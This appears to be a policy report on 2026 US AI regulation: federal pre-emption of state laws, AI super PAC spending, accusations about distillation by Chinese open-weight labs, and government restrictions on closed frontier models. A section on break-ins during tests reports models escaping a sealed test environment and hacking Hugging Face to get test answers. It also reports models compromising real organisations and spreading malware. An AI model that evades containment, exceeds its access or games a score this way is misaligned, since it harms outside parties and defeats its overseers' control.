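Congress can pre-empt, or override, state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on the enforcement of most state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order cannot repeal them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the federal government as actively opposing state attempts to regulate frontier AI.

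Supporters of pre-emption argue that fifty different sets of rules would be hardest on small companies. The argument is serious for AI laws in general, since states have introduced more than a thousand AI bills on subjects from hiring to chatbots. It is much weaker for the frontier safety laws, because their main duties start at $500 million in revenue, and the companies that must comply with several of these laws at once have the largest legal departments.

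In May 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed that Congress require transparency from developers in exchange for suspending state AI laws. He seemed to rule out mandatory safety standards. Transformer argued that the Illinois law had made this offer untenable, because safety campaigners would now insist on outside audits in any federal deal. By late July a broader House bill, the FRONTIER Act, was under discussion. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) said it could become the first comprehensive national framework for frontier AI.

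A company that was using state safety laws to protect itself from competition would want to keep them. OpenAI, Meta and Google have all favoured a national standard that would replace them, as has Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic has said it would also accept a national standard, but it opposed the 2025 moratorium, which would have blocked state laws without replacing them with federal rules.

### Money in the 2026 elections

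The dispute over state laws moved into the midterms through super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a super PAC network, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) lists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz as donors of $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna as other large donors. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), one of the network's aims is to punish lawmakers who push for state rules.

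A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic has given millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections. That condition has limited effect because a donation for one purpose can free up money for another, but it means the company's gifts can't simply be added to the network's campaign spending.

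The networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, by Sledge's count, and more than 40 percent of it went toward supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in New York. Stan reports that Leading the Future, which wanted to make an example of Bores, spent more than $8.1 million against him, while Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and did not oppose regulation.

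After that, both networks became more cautious. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races also lost. In total, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts the total at $250 million when the cryptocurrency industry's spending is included, and finds that most of the money in competitive races went to losing candidates.

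Leading the Future had just over $20 million left at the end. In October Altman conceded that AI money in politics was clearly not working, though donors close to his company had provided much of it.

It is hard to tell from the results what voters thought of safety laws. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes much of the backlash to anger about data centres, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same night. The donations are better evidence about the companies. OpenAI's president helped to fund a campaign against an author of one of the country's main frontier safety laws. The campaign's other funders included the investors who had accused companies like his of wanting such laws.

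## The 2026 dispute over Chinese open-weight models

By 2026 the strongest open-weight competitors to OpenAI and Anthropic were Chinese. People who wanted to restrict them talked less about human extinction than about the Chinese government and stolen technology, but critics still alleged regulatory capture. In July, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, David Sacks accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. By early December the US government had ordered civilian agencies to remove the products of one Chinese developer, DeepSeek, and tightened limits on Chinese developers' access to advanced computing. American companies could still legally use Chinese open-weight models.

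### OpenAI's submission about DeepSeek

OpenAI had asked for action against Chinese models sixteen months earlier. In January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons before it answers. On 13 March, Chris Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, sent the White House the company's proposals for a national AI plan. He called DeepSeek "simultaneously state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available" and compared it to Huawei, the Chinese maker of network equipment. He warned that the Chinese Communist Party could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm, and that Chinese law required the company to hand over user data.

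His request was narrower than this description might suggest. It appears in a list of possible security requirements for data centres in allied countries, not in a proposal about American companies at home. One item was "Banning the use of PRC-produced equipment ...". (PRC stands for the People's Republic of China.) The clause beginning "that violate" could limit the ban to certain Chinese models or describe all of them. Given what he had written about DeepSeek, the ban would probably have covered its models under either reading.

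In the same submission, Lehane called the choice between open and closed AI a false one and wanted open models to be readily available to developers in allied countries. He also asked for relief from state safety laws like SB 1047, so OpenAI was seeking lighter rules for itself while suggesting that allies ban a competitor's models. This is the clearest written request by a closed lab for action against a particular open-weight rival, and it supports the claim that large firms ask for restrictions on open competitors. However, Lehane warned about Chinese state power, whereas LeCun and Ng had complained about warnings of extinction.

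The privacy argument doesn't justify a ban on downloaded models. DeepSeek receives user data when people use its app or online service, but a company that runs the weights on its own computers doesn't have to send DeepSeek anything. The worry about manipulation is harder to dismiss, because a developer could train a hidden fault into the weights.

Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* observed that OpenAI and Meta both used DeepSeek to justify policies they had wanted before DeepSeek was widely known. One of OpenAI's was permission to train on copyrighted material. Both open and closed developers evidently found fear of China useful in arguing for policies they already wanted.

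### Kimi K3 and the accusation of theft

Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, through its own service on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights on 27 July. The model ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index of overall ability, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and cost less than either. Demand was so high that Moonshot soon had to stop taking new subscriptions. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert estimated that the gap between open and closed models had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, from six to nine. The blogger thezvi put the gap at four months or more in *On Kimi K3*, with six as his best guess.

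On 21 July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on television that the United States could sanction foreign developers whose models were "stealing from our great companies", by which he meant distillation. In a later post he said that sanctions would be "on the table", as would additions to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, then accused Moonshot of copying Fable. According to Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, he said the company had "developed a sophisticated internal platform to conduct large scale distillation".

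Several people who had studied or used K3 doubted that copying explained much of its quality. Lambert thought distillation had contributed "at most to a relatively small degree", and pointed to Moonshot's own improvements in design and training, which the company said made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as its predecessor. Mike Masnick reported in Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) that people he had spoken to didn't see how Moonshot could have distilled Fable 5 in time. Anthropic had only recently released Fable 5, and a US government order had made it unavailable for part of the time since. Thezvi thought K3 was "somewhat distilled". Greg Brockman of OpenAI said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied his company's.

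The government published a more detailed accusation on 8 September. In a joint advisory, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports the agencies' finding that the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024. They called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

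Billions of tokens are a small share of a model's training data. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 100 billion copied tokens would have been less than 1 percent. But a stronger model's worked answers improve training far more per token than ordinary web text does, especially late in training. The figures therefore fit both Lambert's view and the agencies', and they aren't enough to determine how good K3 would have been without copying.

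Distillation is also a separate issue from open weights, since a developer can copy a rival and then keep its own model closed. Kratsios praised ordinary distillation as vital to open innovation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that officials were using the word "theft" only for large-scale distillation that used fraudulent accounts, evaded access controls or broke an American company's terms of service. The terms-of-service criterion is the most worrying for competition. If a lab's terms forbid customers to train a competing model, and the government punishes anyone who breaks them, the lab has in effect written a barrier to entry for its rivals.

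### Dean Ball's prediction

Dean Ball helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and then became OpenAI's head of strategic futures. On 17 July he posted six observations about K3 on X (reproduced in onusoz, 2026). In the fifth, he guessed that the administration would eventually realise that "their best strategy" was to create regulatory risk around Chinese open-weight models. He wrote that the administration didn't need to ban them because it could tell every agency to "issue soft law that creates FUD", meaning fear, uncertainty and doubt. He imagined a Federal Reserve bulletin about possible backdoors in Chinese models. "It needn't be that well justified," he added, because regulated companies would back off anyway.

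Sacks asked whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture, which would benefit Ball's new employer, OpenAI. Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) reports that Ball later denied recommending this kind of "ill-justified soft-law discouragement". His original post reads as a forecast, but he also wrote that there was "a happy middle ground" in how much risk to create, which sounds like advice.

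Sacks called it unacceptable to use regulatory uncertainty as a weapon and complained that several federal agencies had already blocked Chinese AI with little justification, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The Fight Over Which AI Models You Can Use* (2026). Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, also attacked Ball but defended the agencies' decisions as the result of a "democratic process".

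Ball wrote that open models as capable as K3 probably made the world slightly more dangerous, though not noticeably, and that he might be fine with their release. He also thought distillation couldn't explain K3's performance. His main complaint was that open models would deter investment in AI infrastructure. Lambert, who supports open models, agreed. He reasoned that they cut closed labs' profit margins, which leaves the labs less money to reinvest and makes investors value them less, but he considered the resulting slowdown good for society.

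This is useful evidence about motive because, like Altman's 2022 email to his board, it shows someone at OpenAI treating open models as a threat to the closed labs' business. Ball also described how officials could use a security warning with little evidence behind it to drive customers away from open models, which is close to the charge. The evidence doesn't show that OpenAI asked officials to do this.

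On 19 July Sacks made the broader accusation that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". The next day, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that in 2025 officials had considered four measures against Chinese models: adding Chinese labs to the Entity List, issuing a security advisory, making American companies that hosted Chinese models liable for breaches, and using supply-chain rules against the models. Officials who feared stifling innovation had stopped all four, but some of them had since left, and K3 revived the idea.

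A source close to the administration also told Axios that leading labs "or their allies" approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. If true, this would strongly support the claim that large firms asked for restrictions. But the source was anonymous and spoke during a fight inside the administration, and an "ally" could be a think tank acting on its own. Axios separately reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. A company could give such warnings to argue for a ban or for safety tests. OpenAI's spokesperson said that China's progress was "not an argument against openness" and called for a national framework, without explaining how the framework would apply to open models.

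### The Nvidia letter

On 24 July, Nvidia organised a public defence of open models, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which began with 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Mistral, Mozilla and Andreessen Horowitz. The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the original developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace. But they opposed a ban, arguing that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. They asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, fund shared data and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions".

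The letter's signatories defended distillation as a normal technique but accepted that unlawful extraction from closed models was a legitimate concern. They did not accuse anyone of exaggerating risks to protect a business, and they did not mention China, although the letter appeared during an argument about Chinese models.

Many of the signatories stood to gain from open models. Nvidia sells the chips used to train and run AI. If closed labs served everyone, it would sell mostly to a few very large buyers, whereas open models let thousands of organisations run AI themselves, and each needs chips. Part of any government money for start-ups' computing would also go to Nvidia. Dell, another signatory, sells servers. Amazon, which rents out computers and is Anthropic's largest investor, signed as well, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026).

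OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign at first. Masnick wrote that their absence quickly became the focus of coverage, and that OpenAI and Google reconsidered and signed within days. PPC Land (2026) counted 77 signatories in all. OpenAI's late signature isn't strong evidence that it welcomed the competition, because signing had little downside and refusing was becoming embarrassing. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* described Altman as trying to be on both sides of the divide. Still, signing would have made lobbying harder for a company secretly counting on a ban.

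### Amodei's three measures

Anthropic didn't sign. On 27 July Amodei explained why in a post on Anthropic's website. He denied ever having advocated a ban on open-weight models and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He admitted that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, but said that had never been his goal. He also said a ban wouldn't make anyone safer, because it would restrict legitimate American businesses while criminals and hostile states ignored it.

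Amodei's biggest fear was that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. Whether such a government published the weights was irrelevant to him, and he thought the most dangerous model might be one that it kept secret. His second fear was that people would misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves would have serious alignment problems. Here he thought open weights might be riskier, because developers can't monitor or withdraw them. He supported three measures:

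- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
- It should deter industrial-scale distillation.
- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should have to undergo tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

He agreed with much of Nvidia's letter, including its arguments about competition and customers' control. But he doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology he expected the opposite, because an attacker might turn a virus into a weapon quickly while vaccines and other defences take years. He wanted tests to settle such questions. His position was softer than in his 2023 Senate testimony, because he no longer asked for a way to recall a model after release.

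Critics replied that his conditions would amount to a ban. In his full headline, Masnick wrote that Anthropic "just wants to ban everything that makes them good". Bokhari (2026), in *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep*, argued that compulsory tests and a crackdown on distillation could significantly restrict open models, and suspected that Anthropic's real motives were self-serving. The law firm Mishcon de Reya argued that because Anthropic sells its models to the American government, including for defence, its objection is to the wrong state having the capability. The firm thought this might be sound American policy but not a safety argument. Like Masnick, the firm found it odd for AI companies to complain about copying when they had been sued for training on pirated books.

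Part of Masnick's case undermines his headline, because if Moonshot didn't need Fable to build K3, stopping distillation wouldn't take away what made K3 good. Chip controls are a more serious obstacle, because every developer needs computing power. They would mainly affect Chinese companies, which make most of the strongest open models, but they would slow a closed Chinese developer just as much. Of Amodei's three measures, only the tests apply to open developers everywhere, so his critics' argument depends largely on how those tests would work.

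### Taking an open-weight model through the test

A developer that wants to publish a model's weights would first have to find out whether the model is capable enough to need a test. Most small open models wouldn't be, but K3 would exceed almost any sensible threshold. As with the licence Altman proposed in 2023, the exemption for less capable models protects fewer open developers as their models improve.

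A developer can easily submit a model for testing, either by giving testers the weights in confidence or by first offering the model through its own service, as Moonshot did with K3. But Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the British institute planned to repeat its standard comparison of open models once it had the weights. A law could avoid that delay by requiring the developer to hand over the weights early.

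The testers then have to decide whether to test a model with its safeguards in place. An open model tested that way may refuse every dangerous request and pass, but the result would mean little because users can remove the safeguards. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), removing them from a recent model by Zhipu (the Chinese developer also known as Z.AI) costs a few thousand dollars of computing. Competent testers would therefore strip the safeguards from an open model before judging it. With a closed model, they could reasonably count the filters and monitoring that customers can't remove.

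The 32-step hacking test shows why it matters whether testers count safeguards. With safeguards off, the best American closed models averaged 28.5 steps, while K3 averaged 17. Under a hypothetical legal limit of 20 steps, K3 would pass and the closed models would fail if testers ignored safeguards. If testers counted safeguards that users can't remove, the closed models might pass too, but an open model that later reached 28.5 steps would fail. Closed labs could then sell access to models with a level of ability that no one could legally release as open weights.

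A developer whose model fails has to fix it or withhold it. A closed lab can add filters or restrict access to vetted customers, then try again. An open developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, though researchers disagree about how well that works. Amodei also mentioned research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training, which he thought might make open models safer. If neither method works, the developer can offer the model only through its own service, but then the model is no longer open.

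| Design of the test | Could a strong open-weight model pass? |
|---|---|
| The developer publishes the results, but there is no pass mark | Yes |
| Testers leave the model's safeguards on | Usually, though users can remove them later |
| Testers strip the safeguards from every model and apply one limit | Yes, if it is below the limit; a closed model above the limit fails too |
| Testers count only safeguards that users can't remove | Only if it is less dangerous than a closed model would be allowed to be |
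| Testers measure the danger a release adds to existing open models | Yes, if an equally dangerous open model is already available |
| The developer must be able to monitor use or withdraw copies | No |

Masnick's objection is right about the last design and has some force against the fourth, which would require strong open models to stay behind closed ones. That difference in treatment might be justified, since the public can do more with a dangerous open model than with a closed one. The objection fails against the first design, which is roughly what Anthropic endorsed in Massachusetts. In his post, Amodei doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails the test. He had told the Senate in 2023 that models should have to pass, so he presumably wanted a test that could block a release.

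American law also can't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights in China. If the United States alone required tests, American open developers would bear the burden while Chinese models remained available to anyone. Congress could then forbid Americans to use untested models, but Amodei considers that kind of ban useless against criminals. He recognised part of this problem and wrote that effective testing would have to be global and include China. He thought Beijing might agree to limited cooperation against AI-designed biological weapons. Until it does, required tests would give American companies a reason not to publish strong open models, and Masnick's warning that the open ecosystem would end up on foreign technology would be serious.

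### What the US government had done by December

The administration chose narrower measures than the ones Sacks and the letter's signatories feared.

| Measure | Date in 2026 | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|
| White House framework for testing models before release | August | Closed-model developers that volunteer |
| Security advisory on distillation | 8 September | Nobody is bound by it |
| Sanctions over trade secrets stolen from Google | 19 October | Five Chinese companies |
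| Order removing DeepSeek products | Published 20 October | Federal civilian agencies and some of their suppliers |
| Limits on advanced computing outside China | November | Chinese developers and the companies that supply them |

The White House framework provides for voluntary government reviews of closed models and explicitly places no restrictions on open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. The framework added scrutiny for closed labs but not for their open rivals, which is the opposite of what one would expect if AI risk warnings protected large firms from open-source competition.

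The order on DeepSeek was much stricter but covered far fewer users. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security dated the order 24 July, the day of Nvidia's letter, but didn't publish it until October. Civilian agencies had to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove those they had, along with other companies' products that used DeepSeek, though they could ask for exceptions. Johnson's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026) lists the stated reasons: the transfer of data to servers in China, possible malware and the overall risk to federal systems. Like Lehane's privacy argument, the first reason is weak when an agency runs the weights on its own computers.

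China's commerce ministry accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" to suppress Chinese companies and undermine fair competition, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The ministry also objected to the October sanctions, which concerned companies connected to a former Google engineer convicted of stealing trade secrets and were unrelated to distillation or open weights (ChinaTechNews.com's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026)).

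Private use of Chinese models remained legal. Slashdot noted in July that the law did not prohibit American companies from using them, and Udinmwen (2026) found in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that the October order did not affect private computers or personal use. The coding company Cursor had built its Composer 2 model on an earlier Kimi model. Users still have to follow the developers' licences, some of which now require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

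Despite the Entity List threat, the administration had also listed nobody over distillation by mid-October, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. An interagency panel had approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). Listing them might not have kept their models out anyway, because the list controls what Americans supply to a company, and people who download weights from a public site aren't supplying anything. Zhipu was already on the list, yet anyone could download the weights of its newest model.

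On 20 November the Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a seven-month investigation, for which they had questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's developer. The committees found that businesses of every size were using Chinese open models because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones, and concluded that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers wanted. They recommended building one, tracking which models companies use, sharing threat information, punishing illicit distillation and working with allies, with no heading for a general ban.

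The committees argued that Chinese developers were selling below cost with state support to make other countries dependent on them. In July, some investors had called this dumping, and LeCun had asked whether Linux, the free operating system, was dumping too. The dumping argument is openly about competition, so people can use it to defend protecting American companies without exaggerating the risk of catastrophe.

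The committees also had newer evidence of danger. In September, an American frontier lab had reported that Zhipu's latest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. A closed lab has an interest in saying so, but the government's standards institute also judged Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model yet for hacking. Within weeks, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly using a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The break-ins make it harder to call misuse of open models hypothetical. They also support Amodei's argument against a ban, since stopping American companies from using DeepSeek wouldn't have protected the Korean banks.

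The chip controls may have done more than any other measure to delay open models. New American limits in November covered some of the advanced computing that Chinese developers used outside China. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Zhipu's next model had been due in November but might not appear until 2027. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) noted that such delays would give OpenAI, Google and Anthropic more time to keep their professional customers.

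Anthropic had asked for tighter chip controls and will benefit from them. The controls may also keep strong open models off the market for months. To that extent, they support the claim that risk warnings have the effect of protecting large firms from open-source competition. But the controls restrict Chinese developers whether or not those developers publish their weights, and they don't stop an American or French company from releasing an open model of any strength.

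## Restrictions that fell on the closed labs

If warnings about AI risk protect closed labs from open-source competition, governments that act on the warnings should restrict open models and leave closed ones alone. In the summer of 2026 the US government intervened against two new models, both closed. An export order in June led Anthropic to switch off its best publicly available model for almost three weeks, and OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. American and European regulators later questioned both companies about safety incidents. But the labs also proposed new rules that year, some of which large companies could meet more easily than anyone else.

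### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and has much stronger safeguards than Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small group of trusted organisations to defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and almost any person.

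On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive that barred foreign nationals from using two of its models. The ban applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the directive did not explain the security concern in any detail. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the order the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced AI. Ten days earlier, President Trump had set up a voluntary scheme for vetting such models before release.

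The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight models it tested could write the exploit.

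Anthropic was arguing that the government shouldn't withdraw a model for giving help that people could easily get elsewhere. Mozilla and its allies had used the same argument, based on marginal risk, to defend open models in 2024. Anthropic had a stake in the outcome, but the government did lift the controls on 30 June, after the company had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocked more of programmers' harmless requests.

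The administration blamed Anthropic for the order. A senior official cited the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). The two sides were already feuding. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Two days after the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted that every passing day proved the department right to throw Anthropic out (Fortune, 2026).

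The order may therefore have been partly a punishment, which makes it a poor guide to how governments usually respond to warnings about AI. It still counts against the claim that such warnings protect the company giving them. Anthropic had said publicly that Mythos was unusually dangerous, which gave officials a ready reason to restrict it.

The order also worked because the models were closed. Anthropic could withdraw them within hours, which no open-weight developer could have done. A government that wants quick results therefore has a reason to start with closed labs, whatever it thinks of open models.

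At a trade fair in Paris that month, LeCun compared the order to banning the printing press and summed up his view as "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no", according to Kitson. He also called it a fundamental flaw that American models were closed. His objection was principled, since the restriction hurt a company he had been attacking for years. But in November, five months after a government had taken control of Amodei's product, he was still accusing Amodei of hyping the dangers to gain control.

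### What the order cost

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the result as an uneasy truce. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to important new models, assign staff to help the evaluators, and set aside computing power for government tests.

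Anthropic has not published a figure for the sales it lost. Its IPO prospectus lists the June order as a risk because the government could do something similar again and damage the company's reputation. It also warns of "material revenue losses", but Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) makes clear that this refers to the February actions, when the president told federal agencies to stop using Claude. The forecasting company FutureSearch cut its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would go public by 21 May 2027 from about 88 percent to 78 percent. It thought the main problem was having to tell investors that the government could switch off the company's top product, rather than lost demand.

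The damage was probably modest for a company of Anthropic's size. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), it was still in perhaps the strongest position of any AI lab at the end of July, with models near the top of most rankings and a valuation of $965 billion. But lost time matters more in this market than in most. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, as the British testers estimated, a closed lab has only that long to sell a new model before a similar one can be downloaded. The controls lasted 18 days, or 9 to 15 percent of that period.

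### The limits on GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June and offered it to only about 20 partners. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*, described them as approved by Washington. OpenAI said, more mildly, that it was starting with a small group at the government's request and had told officials which partners were taking part. It objected to the arrangement becoming "the long-term default", saying this kept the best tools from users, businesses and people defending computer systems.

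The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, then examined the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer its questions. The department had cleared a wide release by 8 July, according to *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026). During the delay, which lasted less than two weeks, the United States had something close to the licence Altman had proposed in 2023, with officials deciding when his company could sell its model. Moonshot released Kimi K3 later that month without needing US permission.

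### Break-ins during tests

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had hacked their way out of a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access, then broken into the model-hosting company Hugging Face (Kahn and Forlini, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, 2026). The models were being tested on their hacking ability, and they broke in to get the answers after working out that Hugging Face held them. OpenAI described the agent as "hyperfocused" on its score, according to Semafor's *OpenAI agent hacks another AI startup in security test* (2026).

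Anthropic responded by checking more than 141,000 of its own hacking tests and found that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the practice environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). One model uploaded malicious software that ran on 15 systems before someone removed it (Horne, *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests*, 2026).

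Three victims in 141,000 tests is not necessarily a low rate. Estimating how often a model would attack an outside system when it had the chance requires knowing how many of those tests had a connection to the internet.

The two companies' incidents are evidence of different problems. Anthropic called its own a failure of containment. Its staff had told the models to hack something and had accidentally given them access to real targets. LeCun's explanation that the agents did what people asked and the sandboxes were bad fits this case fairly well. It fits OpenAI's much less well, because those models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get out, and nobody had asked them to leave the test or steal another company's answers.

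That behaviour is a small example of what people worried about loss of control have long predicted. The system was pursuing an ordinary goal, a high score, and sought access it wasn't supposed to have because the access would help it reach that goal. This is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's claim that AI has no more goals of its own than a toaster.

The incidents do not come close to showing that AI will kill everyone. The models were trying to get test answers, people caught them, and the known damage was limited. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* drew the more modest conclusion that powerful AI systems are difficult to contain. That refutes the claim that companies simply invented the danger, but how large the danger is remains open to debate.

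The break-ins had outside victims who could have contradicted a false account, and disclosing them gave regulators a reason to investigate. Both facts weigh against the suspicion that the companies were advertising how powerful their models were. The break-ins also provide no particular argument against open weights, because they happened during tests run by closed labs. A rule that only controlled the release of models would not have prevented them. Preventing them would require rules on what the labs do internally.

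### The American and European inquiries

In mid-October the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer-protection investigation it had begun that summer. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

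The agency is relying on its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices, which covers misleading statements about a product's safety. It may also obtain internal safety documents, which could show whether executives believed their public warnings. Accusations about motive have lacked such evidence, and none had become public by early December.

The European Commission had also asked both companies how they contained and tested their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers think a research exemption puts this kind of testing outside the AI Act. If they are wrong, a company could face a fine of up to 3 percent of turnover, which would be about $1.4 billion on revenue of $47 billion, the annual rate Anthropic had reached by May.

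### Three designs for a regulator

By the end of July, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had each published a plan for regulating the most advanced models. Axios compared each plan to an existing institution.

| Author | Existing institution | Who would be in charge | Main power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft | A federal agency | Blocking a model's release from the first day |
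| Hassabis | FINRA, the body that polices American stockbrokers | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | Voluntary reviews at first, which could become a condition of selling a model |
| Altman | International Atomic Energy Agency | An international forum led by the United States | Certifying companies and countries, and denying others access to models and markets |

All three men wanted outside tests before release and rules that covered only a small class of frontier models. This time Amodei was asking for a government power stronger than testing, and he kept asking after the government had used such a power on his own company. In June, Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but complained that the order followed no transparent legal process.

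Hassabis's plan carries the greatest risk of capture in Stigler's sense. A body that depends on industry money will need its largest members' cooperation, and those members will have the most staff to send to its committees. The voluntary stage would let them shape the tests before newcomers had to pass them. Federal oversight could limit this, and so could giving seats to open-source developers, as SB 1047 would have done. Altman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Elon Musk praised the proposal. All three compete with Google, but a sceptic will notice that they could also afford membership.

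The forum in Altman's plan would reward countries and companies for complying by giving them access to frontier models, which works only if someone can withhold those models. A country that could download an equally good open model would lose little by refusing to comply. The forum's members would therefore have a reason unrelated to safety to oppose strong open-weight releases.

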